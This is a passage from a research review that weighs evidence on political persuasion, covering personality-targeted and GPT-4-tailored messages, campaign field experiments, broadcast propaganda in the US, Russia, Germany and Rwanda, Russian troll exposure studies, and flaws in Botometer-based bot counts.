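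The researchers let the model use between one and four personal characteristics, and found that one worked as well as several. A campaign could therefore get the full benefit by, for instance, showing one advert to Democrats and another to Republicans, which requires no psychological profile and which campaigns did long before Facebook existed. David Rand, one of the researchers, concluded that targeting has a real advantage but is "clearly not mind control".

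The test also gave targeting one advantage, because the researchers knew how thousands of people had responded to each advert. Rand points out that a company selling products through Facebook can see who bought them and keep improving its targeting. Campaigns seldom get such feedback, as Hersh also noted, so campaigners have to guess. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, argues that they guess badly, because they are more political than most voters and fail to discount their own reactions to an advert. If he is right, many campaigns could gain more by testing their adverts on ordinary voters than by profiling voters.

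### Tailoring by language models

A language model can write a new message for each person, so a campaign no longer has to choose from a stock of finished adverts. Hackenburg and Margetts tested this with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. They asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts about themselves, including age, religion, occupation and party. A randomly chosen majority then read a message of about 200 words that GPT-4 had just written for them, using between one and nine of those facts. Others read a message that GPT-4 had written to persuade people in general, or one tailored to incorrect facts about them. A control group read nothing.

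The tailored messages raised support for the positions they argued for by an average of 4.83 percentage points, and the general messages raised it by 6.20. The difference was not statistically significant (reported *P* = 0.226). That *P* value implies a 95% confidence interval for the effect of tailoring from about −3.6 to 0.8 points, so the experiment is fairly strong evidence against a gain of more than a point from this kind of tailoring.

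Results varied by issue. On sanctions against China, the general message raised support by 11.94 points and the tailored one by 7.29. On digital privacy, the tailored message did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. Giving GPT-4 more facts made no clear difference.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments for a policy may depend little on the audience. They also suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what particular groups believe, or may have treated every member of a group as its most typical member. A message written for a stereotypical Democrat could put off many actual Democrats. Both the tailored and the general messages were persuasive on most of the issues, so the study does not suggest that voters are hard to influence. The messages seemed to persuade through arguments that work on most people.

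*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found a larger role for personal data. The researchers recruited 900 people to debate questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side by text for ten minutes, against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

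When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant moved towards its side were 81% higher than in an ordinary debate between two people. That means GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without the information, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Human debaters gained nothing from having the same information, perhaps because they had only a few minutes to use it.

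The direct evidence that personal data helped GPT-4 is weaker than the 81% figure suggests. That figure compares personalised GPT-4 with people, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of replacing a person with a machine. The comparison between GPT-4 with and without the data had about 150 participants on each side and a *P* value of 0.04, just below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Salvi and colleagues couldn't explain how the data helped, since GPT-4 wrote in much the same style with and without it, but they suspect that GPT-4 used different arguments when it had the data.

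The debate format may also have affected the results. Participants had to defend a side whether or not they believed in it, and in the other types of debate they tended to become more attached to that side. Part of GPT-4's success with personal data may therefore have come from preventing this. The researchers describe their results as a proof of concept and leave open how persuasive such a model would be in ordinary online discussion.

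### Matching political adverts to personality

The studies by Tappin, Hackenburg and Salvi used mainly demographic and political facts. Simchon and colleagues came closer to Cambridge Analytica's idea by matching political adverts to people's openness to experience. Participants (440 in one study and about 800 in each of three others) rated how persuasive ten adverts were and completed a questionnaire measuring their openness. The researchers used software to estimate how well the text of each advert would appeal to people high or low in openness.

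For real Facebook adverts, ratings fell by 0.07 in one study and 0.08 in the other for each standard deviation between the person's openness and the advert's. Simchon and colleagues then had language models rewrite adverts for people high or low in openness. The effect was smaller for these adverts, at 0.03 for ChatGPT and a statistically non-significant 0.01 for the older GPT-3. These results support the claim that language models can automate the matching, but the automated adverts had less than half the effect of the real ones. A campaign would also have to infer openness from online activity, which is less accurate than asking people, so the effect would probably shrink further.

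Other studies have also found that matching helps. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found in four studies with 1,788 participants that messages personalised by ChatGPT were more influential than non-personalised ones. Telling people about the targeting doesn't seem to protect them. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found in three studies that adverts matched to personality remained more persuasive despite pop-up warnings.

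The broadest evidence is a 2022 meta-analysis, cited by Simchon and colleagues, that pooled 702 experimental tests of matching messages to people's motivations. It found an average correlation of 0.17 between matching and persuasion. For two groups of equal size, that is a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, which is far from trivial. But the analysis combined effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and covered many kinds of motivation, so we can't use the average to estimate an effect on votes.

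### Why the results differ

The studies differ in what they tailored, what they knew about each person, and what they compared the tailored message with.

| Study | What varied | What the researchers matched it to | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues (2017) | Images and wording of commercial adverts | Extraversion or openness, inferred from one like | Mismatched or standard advert |
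| Tappin and colleagues | Choice among finished videos | One to four characteristics, such as party | Best single video, or a random one |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | A new 200-word message | One to nine demographic and political facts | General message, or one tailored to wrong facts |
| Simchon and colleagues | Style of political adverts | Openness, from a questionnaire | Less well-matched advert |
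| Salvi and colleagues | Arguments in a live debate | Six demographic and political facts | GPT-4 without the facts, or a person |

Much of the disagreement between studies probably comes from what they compare tailored messages with. In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, correctly tailored messages raised support by 4.83 points on average and messages tailored to the wrong facts about the reader raised it by 3.12, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap was clear on support for NATO, which rose by 5.62 points with correct tailoring and 0.96 with incorrect tailoring. Comparing only these two kinds of message would have suggested that tailoring works very well, but the general message raised support for NATO by 8.37 points. Tailoring to the wrong facts made messages less persuasive, and correct tailoring avoided this harm but did not improve on a good general message.

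Matz and colleagues' beauty and crossword campaigns, like the studies by Simchon and colleagues, compared better-matched adverts with worse-matched ones. They show that sending introverts an advert designed for extraverts is a mistake. But a campaign deciding whether to buy personality data needs to know how matched adverts compare with the best single advert it could run without the data. Of the political studies, those by Tappin and by Hackenburg and Margetts come closest to testing this. Tappin found a gain mainly on a single issue, and Hackenburg and Margetts found none.

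Another difference between these two studies is that Tappin and colleagues had data on which adverts had worked on which people, whereas GPT-4 tailored its messages using only general knowledge about groups. A model given good data on how people had responded to earlier messages might tailor more successfully than GPT-4 did.

The difference between Hackenburg and Margetts's results and those of Salvi and colleagues is harder to explain, because both studies gave GPT-4 similar facts about the participants. A conversation gives a model several chances to use those facts, and Hackenburg and Margetts expected that personalisation might help more in dialogue. But the study by Salvi and colleagues was about a tenth the size, so it may have overestimated the benefit by chance. A much larger study of chatbots in 2025 found only small gains from personalisation, which favours the second explanation.

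Simchon and colleagues' figure of 2,490 more people persuaded per 100,000 came from ratings, whereas Matz and colleagues counted about five extra purchases per 100,000. The products and messages also differed, but the gap is this large mostly because a good rating is much easier to get than a purchase.

### What investigators found at Cambridge Analytica

None of these experiments used Cambridge Analytica's own models or adverts. The best evidence about those comes from the Information Commissioner's Office, which seized the firm's computers and servers and reported its conclusions to the British parliament in October 2020. It found that the firm had mostly used familiar methods and widely available software to make predictions from commercial data. The firm's claim to hold more than 5,000 data points on each American adult may have been exaggerated.

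The firm's models had some success in predicting the characteristics of the people whose data was used to build them, but the regulator thought they were probably much less accurate for everyone else. This is a common problem, because a model can pick up coincidences in its original data that don't hold for new people. It was especially serious here because almost none of the people who see a campaign advert would have taken the firm's survey.

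The regulator found no evidence that Cambridge Analytica or its parent company, SCL, took part in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries about UK Independence Party data, which they do not seem to have pursued. Simchon and colleagues write that Cambridge Analytica was involved in the Vote Leave campaign, but AggregateIQ, a Canadian company linked to SCL, did that work. The regulator's finding makes it very unlikely that Cambridge Analytica's profiling affected the referendum. It does not settle what Cambridge Analytica achieved in the United States, where it did work for campaigns, because the regulator investigated how the firm used personal data and did not test its adverts on voters.

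## Field and natural experiments on campaigns and broadcasting

Researchers have tested many campaigns' leaflets, phone calls, doorstep visits and adverts during real elections, although Cambridge Analytica never published a test of its adverts on voters. The results provide a baseline for judging newer tools. Experiments on American campaigns suggest adverts persuade very few people. Studies of radio and television have sometimes found much larger effects on votes and violence.

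### Campaign contact

The broadest evidence comes from *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman 2018), which combined 40 earlier studies with nine new ones. Kalla and Broockman call all 49 studies field experiments, although a few, including two of their own, did not randomly assign who was contacted. In every study, a real campaign chose the voters and the message. Kalla and Broockman concluded that the best estimate of campaign contact's effect on Americans' choice of candidate in a general election is zero.

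When campaigns contacted people in the last two months before a general election, phone calls and doorstep visits raised support by an estimated average of 0.58 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.50 to 1.66). For mail, television and online adverts, the average was 0.28 points (−0.27 to 0.83). Both intervals include zero but also allow for a positive effect. These are mostly effects on people the campaigns reached, so failure to reach voters cannot be the only reason they are small.

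For their own experiments, Kalla and Broockman worked with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers door to door. It first invited voters by mail to take online surveys on dozens of subjects, so that they would not connect the surveys with the canvassing. Canvassers then gave each voter who answered the door a randomly assigned message, either persuasive or placebo. The researchers compared only people who had opened the door. In the experiments that measured support within two months of the 2016 election, the estimated effect on support for the canvassers' candidates was about −0.25 points, with an interval from roughly −2.2 to 1.7 points.

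The canvassers did persuade voters in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, where they raised support for their candidate by about 11 points, measured a week after the visit. Kalla and Broockman think that party labels explain much of the difference between primaries and general elections. All the candidates in a primary belong to the same party, so voters can't use party to choose between them. In a general election most voters can, and by the autumn they have already heard the main arguments from both sides.

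Timing also mattered. Television adverts for Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, raised his support by 5.4 points when they ran many months before an election, but the gain disappeared within a week. In Ohio in 2016, canvassing in late August and early September raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by 5.9 points, but the effect was gone when researchers surveyed the same voters again near election day. Similar canvassing later in the campaign had no detectable effect even at first.

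Rival campaigns did not know which voters were in the treatment and control groups, so their messages reached both equally. They therefore did not produce these results by winning back the voters that canvassers had persuaded. But rival messages may have made everyone harder to persuade, which is part of Kalla and Broockman's explanation.

They found a few exceptions, which they warn could be flukes. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and sent mail only to those who shared its position, telling them that the Republican senator did not consistently support abortion rights. The mail changed the vote by 3.9 points. In North Carolina in 2016, a flyer attacking the Republican governor seemed to win over black voters but put off white voters, so the organisation took many white voters off its list. Both campaigns relied on data from voter surveys or an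 earlier experiment, which most campaigns cannot afford to collect on a large scale. Tappin and colleagues had a similar advantage when they targeted adverts.

### Adverts that people had to watch

A leaflet may fail because nobody reads it. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, avoided this problem by paying people to watch adverts. In 29 separate weeks between March and November 2016, they showed participants recruited by the polling firm YouGov either one or two current presidential campaign adverts or a car insurance advert, and questioned them immediately afterwards. The 59 experiments covered 49 adverts and 34,000 people. These were survey experiments, not field experiments, but they took place during the campaign.

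On average, an advert moved a candidate's favourability by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, a statistically significant effect. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not significant (the interval ran from about −0.7 to 2.1 points). Attack adverts were about as effective as positive ones, and effects were similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents. The researchers concluded that campaigns should think carefully before paying to tailor adverts to particular audiences.

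They estimate that the true effects on voting intentions have a standard deviation of 2 points, which is more variation than the title suggests. Their test could not clearly distinguish this variation from chance, but if the estimate is right, an advert two standard deviations above the average would gain almost 5 points. A campaign might therefore gain something by finding its best adverts, and many try to. Hewitt et al. (2024) obtained the records of Swayable, a company that runs survey experiments on adverts for campaigns. Its tests covered candidates in all 11 US Senate races that the Cook Political Report rated as toss-ups before the 2020 and 2022 elections. Some campaigns therefore get more feedback on persuasion than Hersh's testimony suggested, though this feedback comes only from surveys.

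Coppock and his co-authors also asked what would have happened if journals had published only their statistically significant results on favourability. Readers would have seen four large effects, three of them the opposite of what the advertiser wanted, and might have invented theories to explain the differences. The same could happen with any new persuasion technology that researchers study in many small experiments.

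### Whole advertising programmes

Most of these studies tested one contact or one advert. The pollster Mark Mellman compared this to giving people a single potato chip and checking whether their health had changed. Many effects that are each too small to detect could add up to a large one.

*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested far more advertising per person. During the 2020 presidential campaign, the left-leaning organisation Acronym spent $8.9 million on social media adverts in five closely contested states, aiming to turn moderate voters who paid little attention to politics against Donald Trump. It randomly assigned some voters to receive none of its adverts. The study compared 1,711,547 people in the treatment group with 287,735 in the control group. People in the treatment group whom the platforms could identify saw an average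 of 754 adverts from the campaign over eight months.

The researchers used public records to check who had voted. Overall, the programme changed turnout by −0.06 percentage points, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.17. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people a statistical model classed as leaning towards Joe Biden, and fell by 0.3 points among those classed as leaning towards Trump. The 0.7-point difference was only just statistically significant at the usual threshold. Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis in *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'* and confirmed these results, but a different statistical method gave larger effects.

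The figures are intention-to-treat effects, and the platforms matched only about 60% of the treatment group to an account. If the adverts had no effect on the rest, the difference among people who could see them was about 1.2 points, which is still small for hundreds of adverts. *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* reports that Acronym spent slightly more on persuasion in February than in any other month, so some of the effect may have faded before the vote. The study also can't show whether the adverts changed anyone's choice of candidate, because the ballot is secret.

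*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Meta removed all political adverts from the feeds of randomly chosen participants for six weeks before the 2020 election and replaced them with other adverts. Participants were then asked how they had voted. This was also a field experiment, since they kept using their own accounts and did not know that the study concerned adverts. The samples included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, and the average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political adverts a week. Removing the adverts had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout or views of the candidates. For another group, Meta removed only adverts that campaigns had targeted using data such as lists of voters or visitors to their websites, which also had no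 clear effect.

People mostly saw adverts from their own party, so Allcott and colleagues estimated what each party gained among its supporters. They estimated that Facebook adverts gained 2 net votes per 100 users, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2, counting a voter who switches from one candidate to the other as two votes. They could rule out a gain of more than 30 net votes per $1,000 spent, and they cite an estimate of about six votes per $1,000 for television. Facebook adverts could therefore have been several times as cost-effective as television adverts without the study detecting it.

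Only 26% of the presidential adverts that control-group users saw on Facebook were meant to persuade, while 46% were requests for donations. Undecided voters saw fewer political adverts than people who had already decided. The experiment is good evidence about what campaigns achieved with Facebook in 2020, but weaker evidence about what a campaign focused on persuasion could achieve there.

### Fox News and Russian television

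Researchers can't randomly give some towns a news channel for several years, but cable companies and transmitters have sometimes produced a similar pattern by accident. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) used the uneven spread of Fox News, a conservative channel that began broadcasting in October 1996. Neighbouring towns often had different cable companies, which added the channel in different years. By November 2000 it was available in about 20% of the 9,256 towns in the study.

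Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican share of the vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in similar towns without it. The towns that later got the channel had not been moving towards the Republicans before it existed, so it is less likely that Fox News arrived in places that were already becoming more conservative. But an earlier draft of the paper that reports this estimate found no effect, so the result may depend on the researchers' choices of data and method.

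The campaign experiments do not rule out effects as large as half a point. But only a minority of people in these towns watched Fox News, so the estimated effect on viewers is larger. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that the channel persuaded 3% to 8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican, if anyone who had watched in the past week counts as a viewer. The rate is 11% to 28% if only people who had watched for at least half an hour at a stretch count. Kalla and Broockman's average for mail and adverts implies a persuasion rate of about 0.6%, with an upper limit of about 1.7%, if half of voters would have supported the candidate anyway.

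DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate the national effect at about 200,000 votes and think it was probably enough to decide the close 2000 election. The effect was just as large in 2004. It also extended to Senate races that the channel barely covered, which suggests that viewers had become more conservative in general, rather than only warming to George W. Bush.

Television had a much larger effect in Russia's 1999 parliamentary election. NTV was the only national channel independent of the government, and its signal reached about three quarters of the population. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared areas that could receive NTV with areas that could not, where the difference in reception appeared unrelated to the areas' politics. It found that NTV reduced the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote of the main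 opposition parties by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points.

The government party, Unity, was only a few months old, so few voters can have had a settled loyalty to it. In Enikolopov and colleagues' survey, 11% of respondents intended to vote for Unity before the election and 28% said afterwards that they had, although somewhat different numbers of people answered the two questions. Support in an American general election almost never shifts that much in the final weeks. According to Enikolopov and colleagues' 2009 working paper, NTV also had less effect on people who knew more about politics or had other sources of political news, and more effect on retired people, who watched more television.

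One broadcast may have affected Brazil's 1989 presidential election. Before the runoff, the dominant network, Globo, showed debate highlights that it had edited to favour Fernando Collor over Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. *Edited Democracy* reports evidence that access to Globo's signal between the two rounds of voting reduced Lula's share of the vote. In a later online experiment, people who watched Globo's coverage were over 20 percentage points more likely to choose Collor than people who watched part of the actual debate. That figure comes from a hypothetical vote decades later, so it isn't an estimate of the effect in 1989.

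### Radio in Nazi Germany and Rwanda

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared areas with better and worse access to radio. Before 1933 the government broadcast political news favourable to itself, and support for the Nazis grew more slowly where people could listen. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the state radio monopoly broadcast Nazi propaganda, and in the campaign for the March election the effect reversed. Radio later helped the party recruit members and led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities. The propaganda worked best where anti-Semitism had historically been strong and backfired where it had been weak.

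The Rwandan station RTLM encouraged violence against the Tutsi minority before and during the 1994 genocide. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared villages where hills blocked the station's signal with nearby villages that could receive it. He measured participation by the number of people prosecuted for genocide crimes in local courts. He attributed about 10% of the violence, or about 51,000 perpetrators, to the broadcasts. Much of the effect on militia violence was indirect, because violence in villages that received the signal drew in people from neighbouring villages.

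This estimate is disputed. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, argued that people who could receive the signal did not necessarily listen, and that researchers need qualitative evidence before they treat access as exposure to the message. The political scientist Scott Straus had earlier interviewed convicted perpetrators and concluded that pressure from people they knew mattered more than radio. His interviews don't directly contradict the 10% figure, which leaves 90% of the violence to other causes, but they are evidence against the claim that radio was the main cause of the genocide. Prosecutions are also an imperfect count of perpetrators, since they depend on surviving witnesses and on how each court worked.

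### When mass persuasion has been large

The campaign and broadcasting studies differ in several ways at once.

| Case | Exposure | Other messages | Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact before US general elections | Usually one message | Many, from both sides | Choice between party candidates | Close to zero |
| Acronym's adverts, 2020 | Hundreds over eight months | Many, from both sides | Turnout | 0.7-point gap between Biden and Trump leaners |
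| Fox News, 1996–2000 | A daily channel for up to four years | Several rival news channels | Vote between known parties | 0.4 to 0.7 points per town |
| NTV, 1999 | A national channel, watched regularly | Mostly government television | Vote involving a new party | 8.9 points off the government party |
| German radio after January 1933 | Repeated broadcasts | The state suppressed them | Votes, party membership, denunciations | Increases, but not in every area |
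| RTLM, 1994 | Broadcasts over months | Few | Participation in killing | About 10% of the violence, disputed |

Repetition alone does not explain the larger effects, because Acronym's hundreds of adverts had little effect. There is better evidence that competing sources matter, because it comes from comparisons within studies. Fox News had a smaller effect in towns with more cable channels, and NTV had a smaller effect on people with other sources of news. A similar comparison supports the importance of party loyalty, since the same canvassers could persuade voters in a primary but not in a general election.

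The effect of trust is harder to isolate because none of these studies varied it separately from the amount of exposure. People choose to watch a news channel, often for years, whereas a campaign advert interrupts them and comes from someone who plainly wants their vote. The type of outcome also matters, because a person can denounce a neighbour or join a militia without abandoning a party they have always supported, and a group that is already hostile may need encouragement more than persuasion.

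The medium seems to matter less than these conditions. Among the studies that Allcott and colleagues compare with their own, by far the largest estimate is 23 votes per 1,000 views, for Facebook adverts about Mexican local governments' performance before the 2018 municipal elections. The estimate for Facebook adverts in the 2020 US election is less than one vote per 1,000 views. The Mexican estimate has a standard error of 14, so it could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that American results apply everywhere.

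Some of the gap between the two groups comes from their methods. A field experiment that assigns individuals at random misses effects that spread to the control group, such as when a viewer repeats an argument to a neighbour. Comparing whole towns or villages captures much of that spread, which was an important part of the estimate in Rwanda. However, natural experiments depend on reception being unrelated to anything else that affected the outcome, which researchers can only partly check.

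The broadcasting cases are also few, and researchers may have chosen them because the history suggested a strong effect. Kalla and Broockman searched for unpublished studies and learned of at least five more experiments with null results. The broadcasting studies discussed here do not come from a similar search, so they can show that large effects are possible but not how often they occur.

Leaving the broadcasting cases out of a reference class favours small estimates. Experiments on American general elections mostly measure what one more message adds to an argument that voters have been hearing for months. They are useful for predicting the effect of a new way of making campaign adverts, including psychographic ones, but much less useful for predicting the effect of a source that people consult every day, trust more than its rivals and seldom check against anything else. A forecast for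 such a source should start from a wider range of cases.

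## Exposure studies of bots and troll accounts

Researchers can randomly assign voters to receive a campaign's adverts, but they can't do the same with covert posts from a foreign government. Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, call such an experiment highly unethical. Most of the evidence about troll accounts therefore comes from exposure studies, which work out who could have seen the posts and whether those people's views changed more than other people's. The main studies covered Russian accounts on Twitter and detected no effect on opinions or votes. People who think online interference decided an election rely on other evidence, such as correlations between tweets and votes.

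### How an exposure study works

A survey firm recruits people who agree to share their Twitter usernames, and asks them about politics before and after a period such as an election campaign. Researchers collect the posts and retweets of every account each person follows, and count the posts by known troll accounts that could have appeared in that person's feed. They then check whether views changed more among people who could have seen more troll posts.

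An exposure study can show how many people had a campaign's posts in their feeds, who those people were, and how much other political content their feeds contained. But a post in a feed is only a potential exposure, because the person may have scrolled past it or not logged in that day.

Effects on opinions are harder to establish, because nobody assigned the posts at random. People who follow many political accounts get more troll posts, and they may change their minds for other reasons. Comparing each person's answers with their earlier ones removes the influence of fixed characteristics, such as where they grew up, but not of anything that changed during the campaign. If some Republicans who doubted Donald Trump in the spring supported him by the autumn, and also followed accounts that retweeted trolls, the study could wrongly attribute the change to the trolls.

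### Russian posts in the 2016 campaign

One study followed 1,496 American Twitter users through the 2016 presidential election. YouGov surveyed them in April and late October, and asked after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed, and used Twitter's list to identify accounts run by foreign influence campaigns, mainly Russia's Internet Research Agency.

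About 63% of the panel had at least one Russian post in their feeds over eight months, which implies about 32 million Americans. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. The average of four overstates what most users received, because 1% of users received 70% of the exposures and 10% received 98%. In each week of that month, the median user received none. Ordinary political content was less concentrated, with 1% of users receiving 24% of the posts from news media and 37% of those from politicians.

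People who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did. Posts meant to win votes for Trump would therefore mostly have reached people who already supported him, though they could still have encouraged those people to vote. The posts may also have been meant to discourage left-wing Democrats from voting for Hillary Clinton, but the researchers found no sign that strong Democrats were heavily exposed.

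The survey asked people about their ideology and their positions on eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border. It also asked where they thought the candidates stood, which the researchers used to measure how polarised people thought the election was. The estimated relationships with exposure averaged 0.05 standard deviations for people's own positions and 0.06 for perceived polarisation. For 17 of the 18 outcomes, the researchers could exclude a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. That limit is fairly loose, at about six times the effect Velez and colleagues found after eight weeks of covert chatbot persuasion.

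The limit on votes is tighter. The researchers estimated that exposure changed Trump's vote by −0.18 percentage points (90% confidence interval: −1.15 to 0.78). If nothing else distorted the comparison, this interval excludes a gain for Trump of more than about 0.8 points among Twitter users.

The researchers compare their result with Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, a state Clinton had to win, along with Michigan and Pennsylvania, to become president. The largest gain the study allows is 0.78 points, which would change the margin among Twitter users by about 1.6 points, since a switched vote counts twice. However, only about 21% of American adults used Twitter. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else and did not influence other voters, the margin in the whole electorate would have changed by about 0.3 points, less than half of what Clinton needed in Wisconsin.

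This is good evidence that Russian posts on Twitter did not decide the election by persuading the people who received them. The study did not cover hacking or other platforms, such as Facebook, which estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian content over two years. The researchers also suggest, though they did not measure it, that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which could have damaged their trust in elections.

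### Interactions with trolls in late 2017

Bail and colleagues studied interactions with Russian troll accounts among 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week. YouGov surveyed them in October 2017 and again a month later. About 19% had interacted with such an account, for example by liking a troll's post, following a troll or following someone who mentioned one. On average, these interactions made up only 0.1% of those users' likes, mentions and retweets.

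Interacting with trolls had no statistically significant effect on any of the six outcomes the study measured. Two concerned hostility to the other party: how warmly people rated it, and how they felt about having its members as relatives, friends or colleagues. Two measured how liberal or conservative people's views were. The last two, taken from Twitter, were the number of political accounts a person followed and the share of those accounts on the person's own side.

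The main test was weak because only 44 people interacted with a troll for the first time between the two surveys. A simple comparison of these 44 with the 1,106 people in the control group has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily miss an effect much larger than most campaigns achieve. Bail and colleagues also used older and newer survey data from the same people, which increased the number who had interacted with trolls to 213. They still found no effect, and the same calculation gives a margin of error of about 0.15 standard deviations. But this larger test measured only how people described their own ideology, which probably changes less easily than most opinions.

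Bail and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They had no data on votes and could not determine whether trolls had affected the 2016 election. Their sample excluded independents, who may be easier to influence. Twitter had also suspended many Russian accounts earlier in 2017, reducing the number active each day from about 300 to 100.

The people most likely to interact with trolls had one-sided networks and a strong interest in politics. This fits the finding from 2016 that Russian posts went mostly to committed partisans. This pattern is probably the most reliable result of the two studies, because describing who was exposed requires fewer assumptions than estimating how exposure affected them.

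### Counting bots

Both studies used lists of Russian accounts that Twitter had identified. No such list exists for bots in general, so most researchers have relied on software, usually a tool called Botometer. It compares more than 1,000 features of an account, such as how often it tweets, with those of accounts that people have labelled as human or automated. It gives the account a score from 0 to 1. Researchers choose a threshold and count every account that scores above it as a bot. Bessi and Ferrara used this tool to estimate that bots had posted 19% of tweets about the 2016 election.

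In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) ran Botometer daily for three months on 4,134 accounts. Just under half were easy cases, such as members of the US Congress and the German parliament, or bots that openly described themselves as bots. The rest were accounts that Botometer's developers had labelled and used to train it. They then calculated how the tool would perform if 15% of Twitter accounts were bots. At a threshold of 0.76, which is stricter than most, 41% of the accounts it flagged would be people, and it would miss about 80% of the bots.

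In a sample of 100,000 accounts that includes 15,000 bots, Botometer would flag 20% of the bots, or 3,000. If 41% of all flagged accounts belong to people, it would also flag about 2,100 of the 85,000 human accounts, or roughly 2.5%. The table applies the same error rates to groups in which bots are rarer.

| True share of bots | Bots flagged | People flagged | Estimated share of bots | Flagged accounts that are people |
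|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3,000 | 2,100 | 5.1% | 41% |
| 1% | 200 | 2,400 | 2.6% | 92% |
| 0% | 0 | 2,500 | 2.5% | 100% |

When bots are rare, nearly all the flagged accounts are people, because there are so many more people to misclassify. A researcher using this method would report thousands of bots even if there were none. A strict threshold undercounts bots when they are common. The error rates also vary between groups of accounts. When Rauchfleisch and Kaiser used German politicians as the human accounts, 76% of the flagged accounts were people.

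Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, point out that trying to correct for this with a better threshold is circular, because the best threshold depends on how common bots are, which is what the researcher is trying to find out. Even the widely used assumption that 15% of accounts are bots came from an earlier version of Botometer, whose results nobody had checked by hand.

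Gallwitz and Kreil found that in April 2018 Botometer classified 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots, at the usual threshold of 0.5. A year later the figure was 0.4%, possibly because the tool's developers had added those accounts to its examples of humans. An earlier study had found that 9.9% of the followers of German political parties were bots during the 2017 election campaign. Gallwitz and Kreil repeated it in 2019 with the same threshold and got 51.8%. They examined 109 of the flagged accounts by hand and found no bots. Many had been inactive, and more than a fifth had tweeted only once.

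They then checked 121 accounts that another team had counted as bots in a study of tweets about vaccines. Of these, 116 showed no sign of automation, and many belonged to doctors, researchers or health organisations. The other five used some automation for harmless purposes, such as advertising research jobs. At least two accounts had entered the study by retweeting an appeal for a blood donor for a sick golden retriever, because the appeal mentioned vaccinations.

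Gallwitz and Kreil go further than their evidence when they conclude that the best guess for the number of social bots following German parties is zero. Even if none of 109 flagged accounts is a bot, bots could still make up nearly 3% of all flagged accounts, or about 7,000 of those flagged in 2019. Twitter had started removing suspicious accounts in large numbers in 2018, so the most obvious bots may already have been gone. In the vaccine study, 11 of the 132 accounts they selected no longer existed and could not be checked. A good enough bot would also pass a manual check, especially now that language models can write its posts.

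Botometer has also improved. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* cites a test in which version 4 rated a randomly chosen bot as more bot-like than a randomly chosen person 99% of the time. The test used accounts whose type the developers already knew. Even with this accuracy, many of the accounts the tool flags can be people when bots are rare.

Bessi and Ferrara's count for 2016 probably included many real people, though these checks do not give a corrected figure. Bessi and Ferrara tested only the most active accounts, and very active people can look automated. Gallwitz and Kreil cite a study of tweets about mask-wearing in which researchers checked 500 accounts by hand and found no bots. Botometer had flagged 29 of the 500 as bots, and many of those belonged to people who tweeted a lot.

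### Turning tweets into votes

Three economists estimated how many votes bots had moved. Bloomberg's *Twitter Bots Helped Trump and Brexit Win, Economic Study Says* (2018) reported their early results as 1.76 percentage points for Leave in the Brexit referendum and 3.23 points for Trump. But Mother Jones' *What Effect Do Twitter Bots Have on Elections?* (2018) pointed out that the calculation behind the American figure implied that bots had helped Clinton.

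The published version, *Social media, sentiment and public opinions* (Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera, 2021), is mainly about how people on Twitter react to bots, and this part of the evidence is stronger. The economists used their own rules to identify bots. They counted an account as a bot if, on more than half of its days in the sample, it posted at least ten tweets, tweeted repeatedly between midnight and 6 a.m., posted the same text three or more times, or was new and unusually active.

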